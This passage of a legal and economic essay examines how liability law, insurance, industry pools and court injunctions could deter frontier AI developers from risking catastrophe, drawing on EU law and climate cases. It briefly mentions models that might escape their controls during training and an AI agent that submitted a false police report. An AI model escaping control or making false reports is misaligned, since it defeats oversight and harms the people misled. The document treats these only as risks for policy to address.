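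The ceiling weakens the incentive even more for precautions that make a catastrophe smaller rather than less likely. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would reduce the damage by €4,000 billion, to €1,000 billion. With a 0.2% annual chance of catastrophe, the system would save society €8 billion a year in expected damage. It would save the developer nothing, because the developer would go bankrupt either way.

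Shavell found that this problem weakens fault-based liability somewhat less than strict liability. A firm that meets the standard of care owes nothing, so the last step up to the standard removes all of its liability. If a court held a developer that had refused to delay liable for every later catastrophe, including those that a delay would not have prevented, complying would save the developer €1 billion a year instead of €500 million. But courts normally limit damages to the harm that the breach caused, which removes this advantage, and €1 billion would not cover the cost of the delay anyway.

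Limited assets can also encourage a developer to spend on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an argument by the economist T. Randolph Beard that limited assets act as a subsidy for care, because victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on safety. The subsidy is tiny for unlikely disasters. With a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, a €100 million testing programme effectively costs it €99.8 million.

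### What claimants could reach in late 2026

Using figures from mid-2025, Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, thought it plausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt many of the start-ups developing AI. He considered Anthropic a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. Anthropic then had annualised revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion.

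Anthropic could now pay $20 billion from its cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's pre-flotation filing, puts that cash at $131 billion. At the end of June, only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). About $81 billion of shares were then sold in the November flotation (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Some of that money went to existing shareholders, since the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) provided for them to sell shares too.

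OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 慢富生活 (2026), in *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？*, an AI-written Chinese summary of a news agency report. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) projects that it will use up another $40 billion in 2027. Unless OpenAI raises more, its capacity to pay damages could fall by about half in little over a year, even without any claim against it.

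Google is in a stronger position because it has other businesses. In September 2025, its parent company, Alphabet, reported assets worth about $387 billion more than its debts. The €500 billion in the running example is therefore generous for most frontier developers, and the table shows how much this matters.

| Asset ceiling | Yearly value of either precaution if every valid claim succeeds | If half succeed |
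|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €10 million | €5 million |
| €130 billion | €130 million | €65 million |
| €500 billion | €500 million | €250 million |
| €2,000 billion | €2 billion | €1 billion |

The ceiling in the second row is roughly Anthropic's cash in October, treating dollars and euros as equal. At that ceiling, a developer that considered only damages would run the €100 million tests only if more than about 77% of valid claims succeeded. The AILD's presumptions would not have been enough, because they raised the success rate from 50% to only 70% in the earlier illustration.

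Claimants could reach more than a developer's cash but far less than its market value. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Nearly all of that value depended on future profits, few of which would survive a catastrophe caused by the company's model. If the business apart from its cash was worth $1.6 trillion and lost 95% of its value, claimants could raise about $80 billion by selling what remained. They might raise less, because Trout points out that the start-ups' assets are mostly intangible or consist of their staff, who can leave for a competitor since California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

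A developer could probably sell new shares to pay its victims if it owed less than its business was worth. If it owed $20 billion and its business was still worth $500 billion, for example, investors would have good reason to rescue it. They would have little reason to do so if the damages bankrupted the company, because their money would go straight to the claimants and they would own a company that still owed more than it was worth.

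Victims would also have to share the developer's assets with other creditors. Anthropic has promised to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If it went bankrupt and broke those contracts, its suppliers could claim for their losses, and in an American bankruptcy their claims would normally rank equally with those of accident victims. Suppose the company had $130 billion left, and victims and suppliers each had valid claims of $200 billion. The victims would get $65 billion, about a third of what they were owed. The suppliers' claims might be much smaller, because they could resell the computing power. Sharing the assets would not weaken deterrence any further, since the developer loses everything in any case.

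### Shareholders, subsidiaries and American courts

Anthropic's new shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. This rule, limited liability, also protects a parent company from the debts of its subsidiaries. A technology group could therefore put its most dangerous AI work in a subsidiary with little money, as firms in other hazardous industries have done.

Courts disregard the separation between parent and subsidiary only in exceptional cases, such as fraud, but a parent can be liable for its own carelessness. In 2021 the court of appeal in The Hague held that Shell's parent company owed Nigerian villagers a duty to make sure a subsidiary's pipeline had a leak-detection system. A parent that sets the safety policy for a subsidiary's models might face a similar claim. The PLD also treats a company as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name or trade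 mark on the product, so a group that sells a model under a well-known company's name exposes that company to liability.

For now, this tactic would be awkward for Google, which builds its models into the search and cloud services that earn its money, but it would suit a group that kept a highly capable model for internal research.

A more immediate problem for European victims is collecting a judgment, because most frontier developers' assets are in the United States. The Product Liability Directive (PLD) also makes the importer or EU representative liable, but either may have little money of its own. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce a European judgment. The Hague Judgments Convention has applied in most of the EU since 2023, but the United States has signed but not ratified it.

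State law fills much of the gap. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has adopted a uniform act under which its courts generally recognise final foreign judgments for a sum of money. They can refuse if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant, if the procedure was unfair, or if the judgment offends public policy. The act does not cover fines and penalties, so Europe's practice of limiting civil damages to compensation helps claimants here. A purely compensatory award from a French court should be fairly easy to enforce in California, but France's civil penalty for deliberate breaches probably would not be.

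The main drawback of enforcement abroad is delay. A developer that discounts future payments by 10% a year, which is not unusual for a risky young company, would treat a bill due in ten years as 39% of its size. In the running example, a ten-year delay would reduce the value of either precaution from €500 million to about €190 million a year. This reduction is serious, but smaller than the one caused by the asset ceiling, which has already removed nine-tenths of the incentive.

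If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, claimants would gain little from enforcing their judgments separately. The developer would file for bankruptcy in the United States, which would stop individual collection, and a family with a judgment from a court in Lyon would have to claim alongside the other creditors.

### What insurers cover

Insurance raises the limit on what victims can collect, because they can draw on the insurer's money as well as the developer's. Trout describes three kinds of policy that may cover harm from AI. Technology errors and omissions policies may pay when a carelessly built AI agent gives false information or makes an unauthorised transaction. General liability policies may pay for injuries and property damage, such as those caused by an agent in a physical product. Some cyber policies may pay if the agent creates a security hole, though this is unusual.

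Few of these policies mention AI, but insurance brokers generally expect them to cover most of the harms AI has caused so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright infringement. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity. Trout cites new exclusions for generative AI from Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers.

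The exclusions for catastrophes are much older. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The blackout across central Europe would fall under the last exclusion. The faulty hospital update might be covered, but policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single underlying error, however many people sue over it. If the limit were €5 million, the families of all four hundred patients might have to share that amount.

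The insurance available is small compared with a catastrophic loss. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the real figure was much lower. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies in any industry, such as airlines and nuclear operators, have no more than about $20 billion of cover. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

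If the developer in the running example bought €20 billion of cover, the most that could be paid out in a catastrophe would rise by only 4%, from €500 billion to €520 billion. For a start-up with €1 billion, the same policy would raise the maximum to €21 billion.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. In the earlier hospital example, the prospect of paying €800 million was enough to make the developer test its updates first. If an insurer paid the damages and charged the same premium whether or not the developer ran the tests, testing would save the developer no money. Insurers try to prevent this by making the customer pay part of each loss, charging careful customers less, inspecting them, or refusing to cover anyone who doesn't take specified precautions.

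Moral hazard from insurance is therefore mainly a problem for catastrophes whose damages the developer could pay itself. In a catastrophe that bankrupts it, a developer with €500 billion in assets and €20 billion of insurance still loses the full €500 billion. Weil would reduce the problem further by making the policy pay only after the developer's own assets have run out.

### When insurers make developers safer

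Trout mainly asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. He first looks for reasons firms take too little care without insurance, then asks whether insurers are able and willing to address them.

He expected limited assets to be the main reason liability might fail to deter frontier AI developers, but concluded that they were not. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion. He gives more weight to the race for market share and to safety research that rivals can copy. Developers also share a reputation, so one careless company could damage the whole industry, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged American nuclear power. And he thinks founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

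This conclusion weakens Shavell's argument less than it first appears to. Trout chose $20 billion because that is roughly the most insurers could cover. His test therefore correctly shows that insurance would add little to the largest developers' ability to pay, but not that they could pay for a catastrophe costing €5,000 billion.

He sees the most potential for insurers in rare disasters that hurt people who are not the developer's customers, because customers can punish an unsafe product by leaving. But he expects insurers to achieve little without legislation. He proposes that the law require a few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophic risks for $2 billion or more each, with no exclusions for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that it owns. Ideally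 the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, which would pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. If they refused, the government would make existing insurers offer the cover jointly.

The evidence for this comes largely from American nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Yet it was already insuring operators when Three Mile Island melted down. Afterwards the industry founded its own inspection body, and the industry's mutual insurer later began to require operators to join that body. Safety improved a great deal, and Trout attributes some of the improvement to the mutual structure. How much it contributed is hard to say, because federal regulators could also close a plant, and Trout considers that threat important too.

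Insurance against these losses is also difficult to price. Trout notes that insurers have handled large cyberattacks well. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, but American cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. They did far worse with the pandemic, which most of them had not considered. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. Trout answers that even a crude premium, based on a company's size and the sectors it serves, would discourage excessive activity. That is true, but a premium that stayed the same with or without the €100 million testing programme would give a developer no reason to test.

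His proposal also works best under strict liability. If courts judged fault by comparing a company with its competitors, an insurer covering the whole industry could pay out less by keeping standards low, and would lose money if its own research raised them. This is an obstacle in Europe, where businesses that lose money in a blackout still have to prove fault.

### Compulsory cover and industry pools

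Shavell showed in 1986 that firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily, since much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on their victims. The usual remedy is to make insurance compulsory, as EU countries do for cars. The Product Liability Directive contains no such requirement, and the Commission postponed deciding whether to add one when it proposed the AI Liability Directive.

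Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay every year for the risk of an unlikely disaster. For €20 billion of cover against a 0.2% annual risk, a fair premium would be €40 million a year. If the insurer could see that testing halved the risk, it would charge €20 million. The developer would then save €20 million a year, on top of the €500 million it already gains by protecting its own assets. For a start-up with €1 billion in assets, the €20 million saving would be nearly the whole incentive to test, but it would not cover the cost of a €100 million testing programme.

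Real premiums would be higher. Insurers told Trout that they might provide a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, and he expects the market to fail if the law required much more than $500 million of cover. At 10%, €500 million of cover would cost €50 million a year, so a developer that could halve its premium by testing would save €25 million. If insurers overpriced out of caution, the incentive to test would be stronger than at a fair price, because halving a higher premium saves more.

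Weil has suggested that the required cover should increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A weak model might need none, while a model able to attack power grids might need €20 billion. This would spare small companies that build harmless models, and developers would pay when they decide to release a dangerous model, before anyone is hurt. But it would also give developers a reason not to find out what their models can do, so somebody else would have to run the tests.

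Insurers could not provide enough cover, however. The €2 billion delay would be worthwhile for the developer only if it had €1,500 billion of cover on top of its €500 billion in assets, and if its premiums fully reflected the lower risk. That much cover is 75 times Trout's limit for a single company and more than the roughly $1.1 trillion of spare capital held by all American property and casualty insurers. Requiring it would in practice ban the model. Weil's supporters might welcome that for a model no insurer will cover, but Trout thinks that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a hollow victory.

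A government could instead insure the losses that private insurers won't. In the running example, it would charge about €9 billion a year to cover the €4,480 billion of losses above the developer's assets and private insurance. It would charge half as much if the developer delayed, so delaying would save the developer well over what it cost. Such a premium amounts to a tax on risk, as Trout acknowledges, and the government would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe to set it.

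Pools make companies insure one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear operator buys insurance for its own plant, and since 1975 every operator has also been required to contribute if any plant has a serious accident. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion, which is also the Act's cap on the industry's liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. A pool can exist without a cap. German nuclear operators had unlimited liability and guaranteed one another's payments up to about €2.5 billion.

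Suppose five frontier developers formed a pool in which each had to contribute up to €50 billion if another member's model caused a catastrophe. Victims would receive €700 billion instead of €500 billion. The developer at fault would lose no more than before, but halving its risk would cut the other four's expected contributions by a total of €200 million a year. They would therefore have a reason to inspect it and insist on testing, which few outsiders are as well qualified to do. The five developers' combined incentive of €700 million a year would still be much less than the cost of delay. Companies that share safety inspections would also need protection from competition law, and a pool works badly if every member's model has the same hidden flaw.

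### Whether fear of bankruptcy is enough

One reply to Shavell is that no company wants to go bankrupt, whether or not its victims are compensated. Trout has some sympathy with this. He points out that the simple model counts a firm's current assets but not its future profits, and he doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if the law required their companies to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents.

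Reducing risk is worth more to a developer when its future profits are counted. If a catastrophe would wipe out Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation, halving a 0.2% risk would be worth $1.75 billion a year to its shareholders. That is more than three times the figure in the running example and not far below the cost of delay.

Liability law adds little to a developer's fear of being ruined by a catastrophe, because customers would leave and governments would probably intervene even if nobody could sue. Lawsuits would add the loss of the company's remaining cash and business. Fear of ruin is also a limited deterrent, because the developer cannot lose more than the value of the whole company.

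Fear of ruin can even make a developer less careful, since falling behind its rivals could ruin it too. If delaying a release raised the chance of ruin in this way by one percentage point, the delay would cost Anthropic's shareholders an expected $17.5 billion, ten times what they would gain from the lower risk of catastrophe. Trout thinks many start-ups find the danger of falling behind more vivid than the prospect of being sued. A developer that is running out of money has the least to lose from a risky release, because its shareholders keep the gains if the release succeeds, and if it fails they lose only shares that would soon have been worthless anyway.

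A developer may also survive bankruptcy. American law allows a company to keep operating while it reorganises its debts, often under the same managers. If governments come to depend on a developer for defence or public services, they may rescue it. A developer that expects a rescue has less to fear from the largest disasters than from a moderately large one that no government would consider an emergency.

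## Harms for which nobody can sue

A developer pays damages only if somebody with a legally recognised loss brings a claim before a working court. Some of the worst harms AI could cause would leave nobody able to bring such a claim, even if the developer could afford to pay.

### Extinction and the collapse of courts

A catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to sue creates no expected liability, whether the rule is fault-based or strict and whatever evidentiary presumptions apply. Weil told Filan that such harms are "practically non-compensable", and he puts disasters that stop the legal system from working in the same category. He thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation isn't feasible.

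The incentive can even weaken as the danger grows. In the running example, the developer has an asset ceiling of €500 billion and a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that bankrupts it, so it expects to pay €1 billion a year if every valid claim succeeds. If a quarter of those catastrophes were terminal instead, nobody could sue over them, and the expected payment would fall to €750 million a year.

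Managers' fear for their own lives is a weak substitute for liability. Weil doubts that they would weigh their own deaths as heavily as the loss of eight billion people and all future civilisation. The Commission values a life at €3.3 million, which gives a rough idea of the gap. At that value, halving a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction is worth €3,300 a year to one manager and about €1.5 trillion a year to the EU's 450 million inhabitants. Even if ten managers valued their lives a hundred times more highly, their combined gain would be €3.3 million a year, far less than the €2 billion cost of delay. Most managers presumably care about other people too, which narrows the gap.

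A disaster might close the courts only in some places or only for a time. If European courts closed but Californian ones stayed open, survivors could still sue most frontier developers in their home courts. If all courts closed for five years and then reopened, a developer that discounts future payments by 10% a year would value the damages it owed at 62% of the full amount. But a disaster that closed the courts for five years would probably leave the developer with little money to pay them. Expected liability is therefore exactly zero only for the very worst outcomes, and close to zero for many others.

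### Losses spread across society

Suppose a faulty update makes a popular AI assistant falsely tell millions of people that a large European bank is about to fail. Customers withdraw their savings and the bank closes for a week. It loses €2 billion, and 100,000 shops that cannot take its customers' payments lose a total of €3 billion. For years afterwards, people keep more cash at home and banks lend less, which costs the wider economy another €15 billion.

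Nobody could recover these losses under the EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD), because its closed list of damage does not include financial loss by itself. The directive covers financial loss only when it results from injury, damaged property or lost data, as when someone hurt in an accident loses wages. Most of the shops could not claim anyway, because they are companies and only individuals can claim. A customer who developed a medically recognised anxiety disorder during the panic might have a claim.

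The PLD still allows claims under national fault law, but countries differ on whether that law covers purely financial loss, known as pure economic loss. Germany's main fault provision generally excludes it. In 1958, the Federal Court of Justice refused to compensate a factory for production lost in a power cut caused by a severed cable. In 1964, in another severed-cable case, it allowed a claim for eggs that spoiled when their incubator lost power, because the eggs were property. After a three-week blackout, a German supermarket could therefore claim for rotten food but not for lost sales.

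Under exceptions in German law, a company can recover purely financial loss if the defendant caused it intentionally and immorally, or broke a statute meant to protect people in the claimant's position. Another exception covers false statements of fact that endanger someone's credit, even when the speaker was only careless. The bank might use it if a court treated the assistant's warning as the developer's own statement, but the shops could not, because the warning was not about them.

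French law has no general exclusion of this kind. A claimant can recover a financial loss if it is personal, certain and a direct result of the fault. The shops would have a reasonable case for the week's lost sales, though the developer would argue that their losses followed only indirectly from the bank's closure. A builder whose business shrank two years later because banks were lending less would find it almost impossible to show which contracts they had lost because of the false warning.

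Suppose the chance of such an update is 1% a year, and a €20 million monitoring programme would halve it. The programme would be worth €100 million a year to society. If German law governed every claim, it would save the developer at most €10 million a year, because only the bank could recover. Under French law it would save the developer at most €25 million a year, so only French law could give the developer a financial reason to run it.

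One reason to limit these claims is that a single careless act can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number of people. Another, which the legal scholar William Bishop pointed out in 1982, is that one business's loss is often another's gain. If a single shop closes, its customers go to the shop next door, and society loses much less than the shop does. This second argument is weaker when a disaster closes all the shops at once, so excluding these claims reduces deterrence most in large disasters.

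Damage to institutions is even less likely to give anyone a claim. If AI-generated forgeries persuaded a fifth of voters that an honest election had been stolen, the country might suffer for decades, but no voter would have a loss distinct from everyone else's. A collective action would not help, because it combines claims that people already have. Weil told Filan that lawsuits work well for concentrated harms, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and that a tax may be better for something like pollution. A tax needs no claimant, but a government must be able to measure what it taxes, as it can with petrol, and there is no comparable unit for damage to public trust.

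### People not yet born

A person born after a wrongful act can sometimes recover damages for it. In 1952 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a claim by a child born with syphilis, although the hospital had infected the mother before the child was conceived. Someone born in 2040 with an injury caused by a developer's carelessness in 2030 could in principle rely on the same reasoning.

Time limits are a bigger obstacle. Claims under the PLD expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, unless the victim has already sued. For a model released in 2027, the last possible date to sue is in 2052, though a substantial modification can restart the period. German fault law allows 30 years for death and injury. Even without a limit, distant claims would deter very little. A developer that discounts by 10% a year would value a €1 billion bill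 due in 50 years at about €8.5 million today.

Compensating people born long after a disaster raises a philosophical difficulty that Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a developer's carelessness ruins Europe's economy in 2030. People then meet different partners and have children at different times, so almost nobody alive in 2130 would have existed without the disaster. Their lives are poor but worth living. Compensatory damages put victims in the position they would have been in without the wrong, but without this wrong these people would never have been born.

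Parfit thought one outcome could be worse than another even if it was worse for nobody in particular, so on his view the developer may still have done wrong. But a claim for damages needs a particular person who was harmed. Courts have faced a small version of this problem where doctors failed to detect a foetus's disability and the mother would otherwise have ended the pregnancy. The French parliament abolished claims by children in this position in 2002, but the Dutch Supreme Court awarded damages to one in 2005. The problem doesn't affect claims by people who were already alive, and they would suffer most of the immediate harm in nearly any AI catastrophe.

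### Damage to nature

European law has dealt before with harm to things nobody owns. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany and its oil killed tens of thousands of seabirds. Hotels and fishermen could claim for lost income, but nobody owned the birds. In 2012 France's Cour de cassation upheld an award of about €13 million for the damage to nature itself, out of roughly €200 million in total.

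The French parliament wrote liability for ecological damage into the Civil Code in 2016. Articles 1246 to 1252 require whoever is responsible to repair any more than negligible harm to ecosystems or to the collective benefits people draw from them. The state, local authorities and established environmental associations are among those who can sue. The defendant must restore the environment if possible, and otherwise pay damages that the claimant must spend on the environment. A judge can also order reasonable measures to prevent or stop the damage.

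Under the EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004, public authorities can require a company to prevent or repair damage to protected species and habitats, water and land, or do the work themselves and recover the cost. The directive gives private victims no right to compensation. It imposes strict liability for listed activities, such as running certain industrial plants and releasing genetically modified organisms. For other activities, it covers only damage to protected species and habitats, and only if the company was at fault.

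Training an AI model is not on the Environmental Liability Directive's list of activities that carry strict liability. If a developer's agent opened the valves of a chemical plant beside the Rhine, the authorities would probably pursue the plant's operator. The developer might have to pay for damage to protected wildlife, but only if it was careless and its own activity had caused the damage. In France, an environmental association could sue the developer directly under the Civil Code.

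These laws matter more as a model. A legislature could define another kind of collective damage, such as serious disruption of payments or elections, and name a public body that could claim for it. In the bank example, such a claim could add the missing €15 billion to the developer's bill. Deciding what the developer must repair would be much harder than for an oil spill. A company can clean a beach. It could also pay for a repeat election, like the one Berlin held in 2023 after organisational failures, but nobody knows what it costs to restore voters' confidence in the result. The developer's assets would also limit how much these claims could recover.

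### The climate cases

A claimant seeking an injunction asks a court to prevent harm, so it doesn't matter whether the defendant could pay for a catastrophe or whether anyone would survive to sue. European courts have gone furthest with such claims in climate change cases.

| Case | Defendant | Legal basis | Outcome | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | Dutch state | Human rights | Order to cut emissions by 25% by the end of 2020 | Final since December 2019 |
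| *Neubauer* | German state | Constitutional rights | Part of the climate statute unconstitutional (March 2021) | Parliament tightened the targets in 2021 |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Switzerland | Human rights | Violation of the right to private and family life (April 2024) | Council of Europe supervision of Swiss compliance |
| *Milieudefensie v Shell* | Company | Private-law duty of care | Order for a 45% cut (2021), reversed on appeal (2024) | Pending in the Dutch Supreme Court |
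| *Lliuya v RWE* | Company | Property rights | Claim dismissed (May 2025) | Final |

The claimants won all three cases about state duties and have not yet won either case about private liability. In *Urgenda*, according to the Hague Court of Appeal's account in *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), the Dutch Supreme Court held that a state must take preventive measures against an impending danger even if it is uncertain that the danger will materialise. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had to adopt and apply rules capable of limiting climate change. The court let an association of older women bring the case but refused to hear the individual members' complaints, because none of them was affected severely enough.

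*Neubauer* came closest to protecting future generations. Germany's Constitutional Court found that the climate statute postponed so many emissions cuts until after 2030 that making them might then drastically restrict people's freedom. But the successful complainants were living people, some of them teenagers. The court said that future generations as such have no fundamental rights they can enforce today, although the state has a duty to protect the environment for them.

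Dutch judges have since ordered the state to do more. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the government was not adequately protecting the Caribbean island of Bonaire. *Historic victory* (Wensing 2026) announced the ruling for the claimant, Greenpeace. The state has appealed. On 24 November the appeal court refused to let it postpone writing binding national targets during the appeal, except for aviation and shipping (Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026)).

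Someone could use these cases to argue that a European government must regulate frontier AI more strictly, but the claim would be harder to win than the climate ones. The Strasbourg court gave states little freedom over how ambitious to be because they had already agreed on overall targets for greenhouse gases. They have not agreed on a comparable target for AI risk. A successful claim would also lead to regulation rather than damages from a developer.

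### Why the claims against companies failed

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, based its case on the general fault provision of the Dutch Civil Code. It argued that Shell would breach an unwritten duty of care unless it cut its emissions by 45% between 2019 and 2030, including emissions from customers burning the fuel Shell sold.

The Hague Court of Appeal agreed with much of the argument. It held that a company can owe a duty to help reduce a grave danger if it contributes heavily to that danger and is able to help, even where no public rule requires it to. But the court rejected the claim for three reasons.

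- For emissions from its own operations, Shell already planned a larger cut than Milieudefensie wanted and had achieved much of it. A court can make a preventive order only if the defendant threatens to break a duty.
- For customers' emissions, no settled standard existed. Even in Milieudefensie's own recalculation, the experts' figures for the cut needed by 2030 ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil.
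- Shell could have obeyed the order by no longer reselling other companies' oil and gas. Rivals would have sold the same fuel, and emissions would not have fallen.

Milieudefensie then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. After the hearing on 22 May 2026, Milieudefensie (2026) complained that the appeal court had used a broad standard to find a duty and then a much narrower one to decide what that duty required. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

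In the German case, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked the energy company RWE in 2015 to pay about €17,000 towards protecting his town from a glacial lake. That was 0.47% of the cost, matching RWE's estimated share of historical industrial emissions. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter can be liable for its share of climate damage, according to *De doorwerking van internationaal recht in klimaatzaken tegen bedrijven*, a Dutch article on climate cases against companies. But the court dismissed the claim because the chance of a flood reaching Lliuya's house within 30 years was only about 1%. Critics objected that this estimate left out the cumulative effects of climate change.

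### Whether a court could stop a training run

If a Dutch foundation asked a court in The Hague to stop a developer from training a model that might be able to escape its controls, standing might be the easiest part of the case. The appeal court let Milieudefensie represent present and future residents of the Netherlands, though not the whole world, because climate change threatened them all in similar ways. An engineered pathogen would also threaten them all in similar ways.

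The duty of care also looks promising. The court considered how severe the danger was, how much Shell contributed to it and what Shell could do about it. All three factors would count against a frontier developer. A developer whose model escaped might be the main cause of the disaster, whereas Shell's share of global emissions is small.

The foundation would then have to show a threatened breach. A published safety policy could protect the developer, as Shell's climate plan protected Shell. If the policy promised to pause training when certain tests showed danger, the judge would probably presume that the company meant to do so. The foundation would have a much better case if it could prove that the developer was about to skip those tests. It might struggle to find out, because companies rarely announce a training run in advance.

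The lack of an agreed standard would be at least as serious a problem as it was in the case against Shell. Experts' estimates of the right cut in oil emissions differed by a factor of less than two, while credible estimates of the risk from AI could differ by a factor of a hundred. The precautionary principle, under which a court or regulator may act before the science is certain, would only partly help. The Hague court said the principle applies to uncertainty about an activity's consequences but cannot supply a missing legal standard, and for AI both the consequences and the standard are uncertain.

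A narrower request would avoid some of this difficulty. In April 2026 Milieudefensie brought a second case asking a court to stop Shell from developing new oil and gas fields (Climate Case Chart's *Milieudefensie et al v Shell plc*). The appeal court in the first case had left open whether new fields would breach Shell's duty. The law firm Loyens & Loeff sees the second case as part of a trend towards demanding specific preventive conduct instead of abstract targets (*Background of the Shell litigation*). Similarly, a foundation could ask for an order barring a developer from starting training until outsiders have tested the isolation of the computers.

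The developer would reply that a rival will soon train a similar model anyway. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. An order against one company achieves little if the fear is that criminals will misuse the finished model, and a rival will release an equally capable one three months later. It achieves more if the model might escape during training, because stopping the run removes a danger that the rival's later run doesn't replace. The Hague court noted that competitors find it harder to make up for a limit on production than for a limit on sales.

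German law offers another route. Owners can demand protection from a threatened interference with their property, and courts have extended this protection to life and health. A 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe comes to about 5.8% over 30 years, well above the 1% in Lliuya's case. But the Hamm court in that case looked at the danger to his own house. If the catastrophe would injure one European in ten, each claimant's personal risk over 30 years would be about 0.6%, and a court that followed the Hamm ruling would probably dismiss the claim.

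Even a successful claimant would have trouble enforcing the order. Most large training runs take place in the United States, and the California act that helps Europeans collect damages covers only money judgments. A Dutch court could threaten daily penalties for disobedience, but could collect them only from assets within its reach, so the order would work far better against Mistral than against OpenAI. Litigation is also slow. Milieudefensie began its first case in 2018 and is still waiting for a final ruling, while a training run may last a few months. Dutch courts can grant urgent interim orders, but a judge would be reluctant to do so when the science is disputed.

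A court could therefore use the private-law cases to stop a European developer that is about to omit a specific, widely accepted precaution, but they offer very little support for forbidding a training run only because the model would be too capable.

Statutes have made such orders easier to obtain elsewhere. On 25 June 2026 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for emissions from the oil and gas its customers burn (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). The claimants had sued under a 2017 French law that requires very large companies based in France to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm. That law does not cover American developers or a company as small as Mistral. In November Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the government's approval of three offshore oil and gas fields because officials had not considered their full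 climate impact (Drugmand 2026, *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*). Campaigners could challenge those projects' permits, but EU law requires no permit to train a model, so a court has no similar approval to cancel.

### The Californian suit

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to halt the development of the most advanced AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the allegedly unlawful practices include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing artificial general intelligence.

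The non-profit claimants rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices but not to award damages. Private claimants must have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time on a threat to its existing mission, so the non-profits need not wait for a catastrophe before suing.

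Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying there is about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. It also lists this summer's break-ins and newer incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. These statements would make it hard for the companies to call the danger unforeseeable, but they don't establish what level of risk is lawful, the question on which Milieudefensie lost.

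Suing five developers together weakens the argument that a rival would take over, although companies in China and elsewhere could continue. The defendants are within the American court's reach, so it could enforce an order that a European court could not. But the non-profits want a judge to halt an entire line of research, a far larger step than requiring one company to run a test. The developers can make the same argument as Shell, reported in Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026), that a court-imposed limit would be ineffective and counter-productive. An American judge may well prefer to leave such a large decision to Congress.

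## Liability after harm compared with the AI Act's duties before it

A regulator can act when it has evidence that a company has broken a rule, even if there is no victim, no recoverable loss and no defendant able to pay for a disaster. The EU's AI Act has imposed such rules on developers of systemic-risk models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

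### The duties and the Code of Practice

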